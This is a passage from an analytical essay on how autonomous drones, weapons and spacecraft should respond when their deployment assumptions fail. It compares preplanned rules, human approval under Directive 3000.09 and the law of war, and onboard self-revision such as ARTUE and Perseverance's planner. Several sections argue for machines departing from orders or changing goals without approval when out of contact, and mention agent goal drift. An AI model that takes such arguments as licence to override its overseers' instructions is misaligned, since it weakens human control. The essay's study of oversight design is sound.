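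The looser rule matters on long missions. Suppose a monitor checks one assumption every minute, has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, and removes a permission whenever it raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system has wrongly lost that permission is 18% after twenty minutes and more than 99% after ten hours. Under the strict rule, only a person can restore the permission, and the undersea vessel may be unable to contact anyone.

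Both versions assume that doing less is safer, which is sometimes false. Suppose the drone is relaying radio messages to a rescue boat beyond the bend in the valley when the wind rises from nine to eleven metres per second. The drone's limit is ten, so it goes home without needing approval, and the boat's crew loses contact as the river becomes more dangerous. Staying would mean widening the drone's permissions, which the operator would have to approve. If the operator is busy with another boat, following the rule leaves the crew worse off. Robotaxis can cause a similar problem by stopping in traffic, as some did during a blackout in San Francisco.

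The rule fails here because it ranks actions by how much they permit the drone to do, not by how much harm they cause. Going home restricts the drone, but it also removes a service that other people depend on. The team could set different wind limits for different stages of the mission. During the survey, the drone would go home when the wind passes ten metres per second. While relaying for a boat, it could stay in winds of up to twelve, if the team has tested it at that speed, and leave once the crew is ashore. These rules are still approved in advance, but they work only if the team foresaw that the drone might be relaying for a boat.

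### Changes nobody listed

The main objection to advance approval is that nobody can list every change beforehand. After analysing thousands of pages, Stumborg and colleagues wrote that their small team couldn't possibly have captured every concern, even though they were collecting only risks and didn't have to work out a response to each. Bloomfield and colleagues give an unexamined hazard as an example of a reason someone might doubt a safety argument. Such gaps are more serious in war because, as Stumborg and colleagues observe, an adversary will try to push a system beyond the conditions its designers had in mind.

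Defenders reply that the list doesn't have to be complete, because its last rule can send the system to a default fallback in any case the other rules don't cover. How much this helps depends on how often the system needs that rule. Suppose an important change happens once every ten hours on average, and the approved branches cover nine out of ten of them. An uncovered change then happens once every hundred hours on average. The chance of meeting at least one is about 0.3% on a twenty-minute flight and 63% on a hundred-hour undersea patrol. The branches help the patrol a good deal, since without them it would almost certainly have to fall back at some point, but most patrols would still be cut short.

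The default also applies only if the system can detect that none of its other rules fits. If the drone mistakes forty people for floating timber, it may follow a rule for timber instead of the default. The default must also be acceptable in situations that nobody imagined, which is more reasonable to expect for a planetary rover that can sit still and wait than for a drone with a limited battery.

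A team can improve its list by adding a branch for each surprise before the next mission. This should work fairly well for a bridge that floods every spring, and less well against an enemy who changes tactics once the old ones stop working. If the system can still reach its operator, the default can be to ask for a decision.

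## The case for making changes only through a person

Supporters of mediation want the system to ask a person as a matter of routine, not as a last resort. When an assumption fails, the system stops or asks, and it continues under a new assumption only after someone approves it. Unlike a list of preplanned branches, a person can approve a change that nobody foresaw.

At the bridge, the drone would send its picture of the apparent crowd to the operator in the van. The operator could phone the sheriff to find out whether anyone has been evacuated to the east bank, or look closely and see that the shapes in the picture might be floating timber. They could also consider things that no camera shows, such as how badly the county needs the bridge for its ambulances. They might then approve a route on the west side, send the drone closer or bring it home.

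The request to the operator must include the assumption in doubt, the evidence, the drone's proposed change and what the drone will do if nobody answers. Suppose the drone has twelve minutes of battery left, needs five to get home and keeps two in reserve. It can wait five minutes for a reply and must then leave. The team has to treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise a radio failure would count as approval of every request.

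One argument for mediation is that people judge new situations better because they know why the mission matters and can get information from other sources. For weapons, there is also a legal argument based on the law of war, which places duties on states and commanders. A machine can't owe a duty or stand trial for breaching one. Supporters therefore conclude that a person should decide whether an attack goes ahead if circumstances change so much that it may no longer be lawful.

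### Stop, or obtain an answer

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Senior officials must verify that a new autonomous weapon's design meets this requirement before formal development begins, unless the weapon is exempt.

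Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for one hour. If the hour ends while it is tracking a truck, or the truck drives over the ridge, the weapon may break off or request new instructions. It must not continue on the assumption that the commander would have wanted another ten minutes.

The rule applies only when the weapon cannot finish within its constraints. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck after twenty minutes, the weapon can still finish on time and inside the valley. Under this rule, it has to stop only if someone included nearby civilians in the constraints and its sensors can detect them. The directive separately requires the weapon's design and planned use to account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

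The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, stressed in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the earlier version neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop. Both versions require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

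The 2023 text replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Several differences affect what happens when an assumption fails.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't meet them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
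| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and attack new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Changes that require a new senior review | No list | Substantial changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures |
| After fielding | Retest when the system changes | Retest, and also monitor for changes in environment, data inputs and use |

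The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most when the radio fails. Under the 2012 wording, someone could claim that a weapon was free to continue after sending a request and getting no reply, because it had arguably sought input. The 2023 wording requires a reply before the weapon continues.

Dropping the rule on lost communications probably matters less, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would normally need senior review.

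The new wording is limited evidence of a change in policy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the 2023 text "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically change the earlier policy, and partly for that reason considered it an inadequate response to the dangers.

### Changes between missions

An operator can deal with a surprise during an attack, but for lasting changes the directive relies on testers and senior officials. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change requires appropriate checks that its critical safety features still work. Testers look for new "operating states", or conditions the system can be in, and may have to test each one. They may also have to retest the whole weapon if engineers alter its state transition matrix, which records how the system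 can move from one state to another.

The testing work grows faster than the number of states. Suppose a weapon can be searching, tracking, attacking or returning. Its matrix of transitions between states has 16 entries (4 × 4), including those where it stays in the same state. If engineers add a fifth state, in which the weapon waits for an operator's answer, the matrix has 25 entries. Even a feature that makes the weapon ask for permission therefore adds nine entries to check.

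Bigger changes go back to the department's senior officials for review. Suppose officials approved an anti-tank weapon for use in a desert, and a commander now wants to use it over farmland, where it may mistake bulldozers for tanks. If farmland differs so substantially from desert that the earlier approval doesn't cover it, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. This review happens only if someone notices the difference and judges it substantial. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception from its waiver clause, but still requires legal reviews elsewhere.

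Under the department's directive, testers must show before a weapon is fielded that people can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. The department therefore accepts that assumptions will go out of date, but puts people in charge of replacing them.

### An overdue revision

This policy may soon change. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI. In early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

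The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might favour. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which fits mediation well. But it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If a weapon works well outside those conditions, there is less reason to make it stop and ask a person, so the two aims could favour different revisions.

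The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A software supplier is outside the chain of command, but if it updated a weapon's list of targets, it would change the weapon's deployment assumptions just as an operator would.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents so that host countries would restrict American bases (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent this. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the answer because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies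 the existing directive.

Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions without replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The difference matters for mediation. If a program in a command centre decides which trucks count as enemy trucks, a false assumption in it can reach every weapon that takes targets from it, even if each weapon's operator follows the rules.

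Congress could restrict the department's choices. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reported that the bill would require weapons to let human operators supervise them, provide ways to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safes that enable manual control. Weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work as expected, though the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds that year. In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust safeguards in the bill.

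### What the law of war requires when circumstances change

The law of armed conflict is harder to change than a directive, which is a policy that a department can rewrite itself. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, though it accepts the basic principles of distinction and proportionality as binding.

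Under Article 52, forces may attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can therefore stop being a lawful target without changing physically. Suppose an army uses a road bridge to supply its front line, then retreats and abandons the road. The bridge still looks the same to a camera, but destroying it may no longer offer any advantage.

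The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no ratio for weighing the two. An attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect from the information available, so a commander can comply and still cause terrible harm by bad luck.

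Both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage of an attack can change after launch. More civilians may arrive, which a good sensor might detect. The advantage may also shrink because another unit has already won the battle, which the weapon's sensors probably can't detect. An attack that was proportionate in the morning could therefore become unlawful by the afternoon, even though nothing near the target has moved. The value of a target depends on the commander's plan, which is a strong reason to involve a person.

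Under the precautions in Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods to minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, has special protection, or can't be hit without excessive harm to civilians.

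### Twenty-four hours over a hundred square miles

Charles Trumbull, a lawyer who has written about autonomous weapons, gives the example of a weapon that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles. Suppose a commander studies where civilians in the area live and travel, then launches the weapon at dawn to destroy mobile radar trucks. The attack is lawful based on that information. The weapon finds its first truck nine hours later.

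Suppose that something that could affect the legal judgement, such as a family moving into an empty farmhouse, happens once every thirty days on average in any one square mile. Over 100 square miles, that makes about 3.3 changes in 24 hours, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 96%. For a weapon that searches one square mile for twenty minutes, the chance is about 0.05%. Most of the changes will be nowhere near a truck, so 96% is not the chance of an unlawful strike, but the commander can't tell at dawn which changes will matter.

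Relying on an average can lead a commander to approve a launch that ends in a strike they would have refused, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the weapon has a 98% chance of finding the truck in open country, where a strike would kill no civilians, and a 2% chance of finding it beside a crowded market, where a strike would kill forty. The expected number of civilian deaths at launch is 0.8 (0.02 × 40). A commander who would accept one civilian death to destroy a radar truck could approve the launch. If the truck then turns up at the market, the expected number rises to forty, and the same commander would refuse to fire.

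A geofence could easily exclude the market if it were on the map, but a column of refugees wouldn't be on any map. The weapon could instead send a picture and wait for approval before every strike, or only when it detects people or buildings close to the target. The second option would mean far fewer requests, but it depends on the weapon identifying the cases that need approval.

### Is a judgement at launch enough?

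Lawyers disagree about whether people can meet these duties by making a careful judgement when they activate a weapon, or whether someone has to supervise it until it strikes.

Those who think activation is enough can point to ordinary weapons. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason. Article 57 requires what is feasible. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On this reading, once a commander has lawfully launched a weapon that nobody can recall, the duty may no longer apply to anyone. The commander's legal responsibility is to choose the target type, area and duration before launch, which resembles Wood's argument that a person can control a weapon by setting its limits.

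Article 57 provides some protection against a commander escaping the duty by choosing a weapon that can't be recalled, because the commander must also take feasible precautions when choosing the weapon. If a weapon with a working radio link was available and would have put fewer civilians at risk, the commander may have been obliged to use it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants more explicit rules. In 2021 it recommended limits on autonomous weapons' targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use, together with human supervision that allows people to intervene and switch them off in time.

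The comparison with artillery also weakens the longer a weapon stays in the air. A shell might fly for a minute toward a place that a person selected, while Trumbull's weapon searches for 24 hours and selects the place itself. Mines are a closer comparison, since they wait for targets that nobody has chosen individually, and states have limited how long some mines can stay active. A 1996 UN protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within thirty days.

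Article 57 doesn't settle the matter, because its clause on cancelling an attack is in the passive voice and doesn't identify who must cancel it or to whom the problem must become apparent. Suppose the weapon's camera records a crowd around the truck, but no person sees the picture. If only human awareness counts, a commander who never looks at the picture has fewer obligations than one who does. Counting the camera's data as well would require designers to make the weapon abort by itself.

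People who want changes to go through a person can still accept automatic aborts, because they object to a machine continuing on new assumptions without approval. A weapon could suspend its attack when it detects a crowd and resume only if a person approves.

Relying on judgement at activation is reasonable when the limits are so tight that the commander's information will probably still be accurate at impact. It is hard to defend for Trumbull's weapon, which has no link and does not expire until the full 24 hours have passed. A compromise is to make the approval expire unless a person renews it. With hourly renewal, the chance of a relevant change since the last approval falls from 96% to about 13%, and if the commander also cuts the area to ten square miles, it falls to 1.4%. These figures assume that the person learns of every change before renewing. They also leave out the workload, which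 would be 480 approvals a day for twenty such weapons.

### Negotiations at the United Nations

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts. There is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

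The group has come closer to agreement on limits. In its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, it concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. A draft instrument that the group's chair circulated in May 2025 also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Someone who thinks activation is enough can accept limits on duration and area, because people can set them before launch. "Context-appropriate" leaves more room for disagreement. One government could argue that a day-long search over farmland needs constant supervision, and another that a good map and a narrow list of targets are enough. The phrase makes it easier for both to sign, but Trumbull's commander could not use it to decide whether to keep someone at the screen.

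The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the legal news service Jurist reported. Military powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate, which they could do because decisions require consensus among the 128 parties. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

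The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol, and most participating governments held that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were only open to negotiating one.

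Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Existing law applies to these weapons, as Russia says, but it doesn't settle whether a commander may stop watching after launch. Until states agree on an answer, each state will decide for itself.

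### When nobody can answer in time

Changes can go through a person only if that person can be reached and there is enough time to ask. In air defence, there may be very little time. A missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in about 29 seconds. If the defending system needs ten seconds to launch and intercept, the operator has about 19 seconds to decide, or less than five seconds per missile if four arrive together.

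The Department of Defense allows for this. Its directive exempts some weapons from senior review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to respond to, fire only at equipment, and have an operator supervising them. The operator can intervene, but the weapon doesn't wait for approval. A missile defence system also works in a fairly simple setting, because few civilian objects fly toward a warship at twice the speed of sound. That makes the exemption much easier to justify than one for a weapon searching a town.

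Lost communications are harder to deal with because an enemy can cause them. If a weapon must get an answer before continuing, an enemy can make it break off its attack by jamming its radio. An armed force that follows the rule strictly gives its opponent an easy defence, so it has a reason to relax the rule during a war. Supporters of mediation can reply that a missed target is usually better than an unlawful killing. That reply is strong when the target is a truck, but weaker when it is a launcher about to fire on a city.

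The flood team's radio can fail even without enemy interference. If the link drops just after the drone detects the crowd, nobody can approve a route along the west side, and the drone has the same dangerous route home as a drone with fixed assumptions.

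## The case for letting the system revise its own assumptions

If the flood drone can revise its own assumptions and loses its radio link just after detecting the crowd, it can return over the west bank instead of taking the dangerous route home. It can do this even if nobody has approved or foreseen the change.

Supporters of this view point out that a drone without a link acts on some assumption whatever it does. If it flies its set route, it relies on what the team knew before take-off. When conditions change once every ten hours on average, a six-hour-old survey is out of date almost half the time, so a camera that misreads one scene in twenty is much better evidence. A drone that keeps the old assumption out of caution is acting on the worse information.

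Distance, like a broken link, can leave a system without timely instructions. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that requests instructions waits at least six minutes for a reply. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reported on a spacecraft meant to complete its whole mission without a command from the ground once it separates from its rocket.

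### Goal-driven autonomy

Ordinary planning software takes its goal as given and looks for actions that reach it. Software with goal-driven autonomy can also replace the goal. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) note in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* that unexpected events can make a goal invalid or impossible to achieve. The software therefore reasons about its current and possible goals while it plans and acts.

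Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced the framework with a program called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). ARTUE controls a ship in a simulation that the US Navy uses for training. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, describe its parts and its three test scenarios. In one of them, the ship sets out to identify nearby vessels and a hidden submarine attacks. ARTUE then works through five steps:

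1. It predicts what should happen. The planner breaks the task into smaller tasks until it reaches single actions, and works out what state the world should be in as the plan proceeds.
2. It notices a discrepancy between the predicted state and the observed one. The plan did not include an attack.
3. It explains the discrepancy by proposing a cause, such as a submarine that the ship has not detected.
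4. It forms a new goal. Rules written by the designers link each kind of explanation to a goal, in this case to identify and destroy the submarine.
5. It chooses among its goals. Each has a preset level of intensity, which determines its priority.

In another scenario, the ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins. ARTUE adds the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. In the last scenario, the ship hunts a submarine and also has to clear the mines the submarine lays. Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well, and that it did worse when they removed any of its components.

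The third step is the riskiest. Damage to a ship could come from a submarine, a mine or an explosion in its own engine room, and each would call for a different goal. If the explanation is wrong, the software may choose the wrong goal and pursue it effectively. A private lander crashed on the Moon in 2023 after its software rejected correct altitude readings as faulty.

ARTUE also has less freedom than the term "goal-driven autonomy" suggests, because its designers wrote the rules that produce new goals and set their priorities. It resembles a list of approved branches, except that explanations, not raw sensor readings, trigger the branches. One rule about submarines can therefore cover many kinds of evidence for a submarine. But if no rule mentions refugees in a lifeboat, ARTUE cannot form the goal of helping them.

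### Costs instead of goals

McKenney and Ruml argue that software can do all this without a separate component for choosing goals. A system built around such a component can fail when it is removed, but other designs may not need one. They propose giving each bad outcome a penalty and having a planner minimise the total.

The planner they used samples many possible states of the world that fit what it has observed. It works out the best plan in each, averages the penalty for each first move across the samples, and makes the move with the lowest average. Suppose the flood drone samples 30 arrangements of people. The east route passes over people in 27 of them and the west route in three. If flying over people adds 100 penalty points and the extra distance on the west route adds five, the east route averages 90 points and the west route 15 (0.1 × 100 + 5). The drone goes west, though nobody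 gave it the goal of avoiding the east bank.

McKenney and Ruml tested this method on a simulated naval ship protecting four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The penalty was one point for moving, 40 for the ship's own destruction and 80 for the loss of a cargo ship. Over 200 random maps, the planner did better than ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or went to help cargo ships under attack. Only a version that could see every submarine beat it. The ship began patrolling without being told to, even though its model of how submarines choose targets was wrong.

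A version that planned the same way but never updated its estimate of the submarines' positions also did much better than the patrols. Much of the benefit therefore came from preparing for several possibilities at once, which a system can do without revising anything. The experiment didn't include ARTUE and gave the ship unlimited time to plan. It is good evidence that a system can change its behaviour sensibly without a goal-choosing component, but not that it does so better than ARTUE would.

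ARTUE is also easier to supervise than a cost-minimising ship, because it can record that it has adopted the goal of destroying a submarine. When a cost-minimising ship starts moving differently, an operator has to work out why.

### Revising compared with stopping

In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compared three responses to a changed situation by simulating five drones flying to assigned destinations on a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazard zones that could jump to new places at any moment. One group of drones obeyed the original order and ignored the zones. Another stopped if continuing would break the rule against entering a zone. The third checked each move in advance and replaced any that led into a zone with the permitted move that ended closest to the destination.

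| | Destinations reached, out of five | Rule violations per run | Penalty points per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and ignore the zones | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 140 to 160 |
| Stop | 2 to 2.5 | 0 | Fewest |
| Reroute | 4 to 4.5 | 0 | About half as many as the obedient drones |

The penalty points represent energy, and the drones that stopped used the least because they often ended their trips early. The rerouting drones were as safe as the ones that stopped and reached nearly twice as many destinations.

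The simulation favoured rerouting because the drones knew exactly where the zones were and there was always a gap between them. The experiment didn't test what happens when a person sends a stopped drone a new route, so it also provides little evidence about mediation. The rerouting drones changed their paths but not their destinations or the rule about hazards. When a situation broke two rules at once, the program arbitrarily picked one to deal with. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues left harder conflicts to future work, such as a drone that must enter a hazard zone to avoid a crash.

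### Replanning in orbit and on Mars

Space agencies have tried onboard revision outside simulations, though mostly on a small scale. The survey *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026) found that research on adapting during operation mainly concerns movement, such as steering a robotic arm around an obstacle. Few studies directly examine replanning at higher levels.

The satellite CogniSAT-6 now revises its own choice of pictures. It tilts 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. Its software checks that image for clouds while the satellite tilts back, then either takes the planned picture or cancels it. In *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) calculated that the satellite had 60 to 90 seconds to do this before it passed overhead. Because turning is slow, they proposed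 starting the turn before the software had finished analysing the image. The first flight test, in July 2025, took less than 90 seconds without human involvement, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Clouds can block the view up to two-thirds of the time, so the possible gain is large, while a mistake loses one picture.

NASA's Perseverance rover has revised its own schedule on Mars since October 2023. Before that, planners on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they left generous margins and the rover often sat idle. The rover has better information because it can measure its own temperature and battery charge. Its onboard planner makes a new schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and when an activity fails or finishes early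 or late (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). If a motor is warmer than expected, the rover can spend less time heating it.

Scientists can also list optional activities for the rover to do if it has time and energy left. Over more than 300 Martian days, 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026) reports an overall gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

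The rover's freedom is limited, however. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, reports that engineers assured scientists that the planner would adjust only the timing of activities, within limits the scientists set, and that people would still control the activities' content. At first the planner had to keep activities in their original order. Later it could reorder them and fit in optional ones. Engineers never switched on several other features because the benefits didn't justify testing and introducing them.

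Perseverance is therefore strong evidence for letting a system revise factual assumptions about itself, such as how much charge its battery has, but much weaker evidence for letting it change its goals. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) proposes that distant spacecraft do something closer to changing their own goals. A spacecraft that discovered a plume of gas would confirm it with more observations, plan a manoeuvre for a closer look, check the manoeuvre against safety and flight rules, and add it to its own commands.

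### The argument from mission command

Armies have long dealt with orders that go out of date while subordinates can't reach their commander. Under mission command, which the US Army and many other forces teach, a commander explains the purpose of an order as well as the task. If circumstances change, a subordinate may depart from the task to serve the purpose.

Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross the river. The bridge collapses and the column heads for a ford two miles south. A lieutenant who moves to protect the ford disobeys the literal order but does what the captain wanted. Supporters of onboard revision argue that a machine out of contact should have the same freedom. The near-disaster at Goose Green suggests that denying soldiers this freedom can be dangerous.

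The argument applies to a machine only if the machine has a statement of purpose it can use. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates a system's mission from its goals, so that designers can add or change goals while the mission stays the same. Deciding how broadly to state the mission is difficult. The flood drone's purpose could be to show engineers the bridge, to get ambulances across the river or to save lives. If the bridge collapses, the drone has nothing more to do under the first purpose, but under the second it has reason to photograph another crossing. The third would let it abandon almost any task for almost any emergency.

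A machine can use a purpose most easily when it can be expressed as a number. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated an uncrewed ship that must protect four merchant ships from simultaneous pirate attacks but can reach only one in time. The order to protect shipping doesn't specify which one to choose. The uncrewed ship did best when it considered both the ransom each merchant ship might bring and its own chance of reaching that ship in time. In a variation, a memo from headquarters reports that more merchant ships now carry water cannons. Software that ignored the memo sometimes protected ships that could have defended themselves. But preventing ransom payments is only part of the purpose of protecting shipping, and the calculation left out the danger to the crews.

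*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) warns that during a long task, an AI agent may start aiming for consistency from one step to the next instead of its stated goal. The paper recommends regularly reminding the agent of its original task, and keeping these reminders separate from decisions to change the goal. Mixing the two, it argues, makes an agent either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift.

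The machine would also need to judge which departures are acceptable. In another simulation by Jones and colleagues, a ship with urgent orders to return to port discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. Under a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of getting back, the ship did reasonably well at both, but it sometimes turned for home after spotting the sailor. Most people would find that unacceptable, because they treat rescue as a duty once they have seen the person. A policy under which the ship never abandoned a sailor it had spotted performed nearly as well, but whoever wrote it had to know about that duty.

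Good subordinates also look for ways to avoid departing from an order. Jones and colleagues describe a ship that must choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unidentified floating object. It sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and comes back later. The ship's designers meant the drone for tracking lifeboats, so the solution depends on recognising a new use for it.

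Jones and colleagues identified seven kinds of knowledge that such decisions require, and none of the ten earlier approaches they reviewed supplied all of them. They didn't study what people would decide in these scenarios, so even their list relies on judgement. Supplying this knowledge is the requirement furthest from being met. A team can write down the limits it knows about, but a lieutenant also knows many unwritten ones.

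Finally, a lieutenant who departs from an order has to answer for it. Machines can meet part of this requirement by recording what they observed, what they changed and why. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite a proposal that a machine that disobeys should explain itself, act on defensible principles and let its user override it. The override needs a working communications link, but the argument for onboard revision is strongest when there isn't one.

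Responsibility falls on whoever allowed the machine to revise its assumptions, which is fair only for the kinds of revision they could foresee. A team that lets its drone choose a route home can foresee that it might choose a bad one. If the drone is allowed to adopt any goal it predicts will save lives, the team can foresee little of what it will do.

The part of mission command that applies best to autonomous systems is the gradual extension of trust. Commanders give more freedom to subordinates who have used it well, and engineers did the same with Perseverance's onboard planner. The planner first controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities, then managed sleep, heating and communications, and then ran a full day of real work. Operators let it reorder activities only after they trusted it on ordinary missions.

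### Plans that nobody tested

A revised plan may be one that nobody has tried. A rover that can do just ten activities in any order has 3,628,800 (10!) possible sequences, before counting changes in timing.

Perseverance's engineers tested each of the planner's capabilities separately instead of testing every plan it might make. They then converted plans the rover had already carried out on Mars and ran them through the new software. They also proved that the scheduler would always finish its calculations. This testing works because a revised schedule changes only the timing and order of familiar activities. A separate check, such as the simple backup controller used in runtime assurance, can catch some of the remaining mistakes.

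By 25 September 2025 the planner had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles, and no fault had forced the team to return to the old method. If those cycles were independent and typical of later ones, this record gives 95% confidence that the chance of such a fault is below about 1 in 3,600 per cycle. Smaller problems occurred. Of the mission's 159 incident reports since the rollout, Waldram linked 25 to the new system, and engineers caught many more of these problems on the ground than on the rover. Those figures come from the laboratory that built the planner. They justify letting a rover reschedule its work, but a risk of 1 in 3,600 would be far too high for a drone that replans over a crowd several times a day.

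Testing the planner is also less convincing when the goal can change. Suppose the flood drone plans to use the air from its rotors to push a drifting raft toward the bank. Engineers have tested hovering, descending and flying in wind, but never a few feet above people on a raft. A final check will stop the drone only if someone wrote a rule that covers the situation.

### The same mistake in every copy

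A lieutenant who misjudges a situation takes one platoon to the wrong place, but machines that run the same software may all make the same wrong revision. Suppose the county flies twenty drones, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking people for floating timber. On average, one drone in twenty will be wrong whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the other nineteen can probably correct it. But if they all come from the same cause, such as low sun on muddy water, there is a 5% chance that all twenty will be wrong together and none can correct the others.

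Machines with fixed assumptions can fail together too, as Sparrow and colleagues warned, but people can look for a false assumption present at launch. A shared mistake that arises in flight may be over before anyone knows about it, and machines can spread it further by communicating. JPL describes plans for a leading satellite to analyse an image and send the result to one behind it, or even to dozens. If the leading satellite mistakes smoke for cloud, dozens might skip the same wildfire. An attacker could also use a single decoy to divert a whole fleet.

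Even a correct revision can cause trouble if every machine makes it. One drone may be right to leave the bridge to help a family on a roof, but if all twenty go, they get in each other's way and none is left to photograph the bridge.

Supporters can reply that drones should check each other's conclusions. If three drones vote and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong conclusion falls from 5% for a single drone to about 0.7% for the majority. If they share the same weakness, it stays at 5%. Voting therefore helps only if the drones have different weaknesses, for example because some carry heat-sensing cameras or run software from another developer. Those differences make the fleet more expensive and require more testing.

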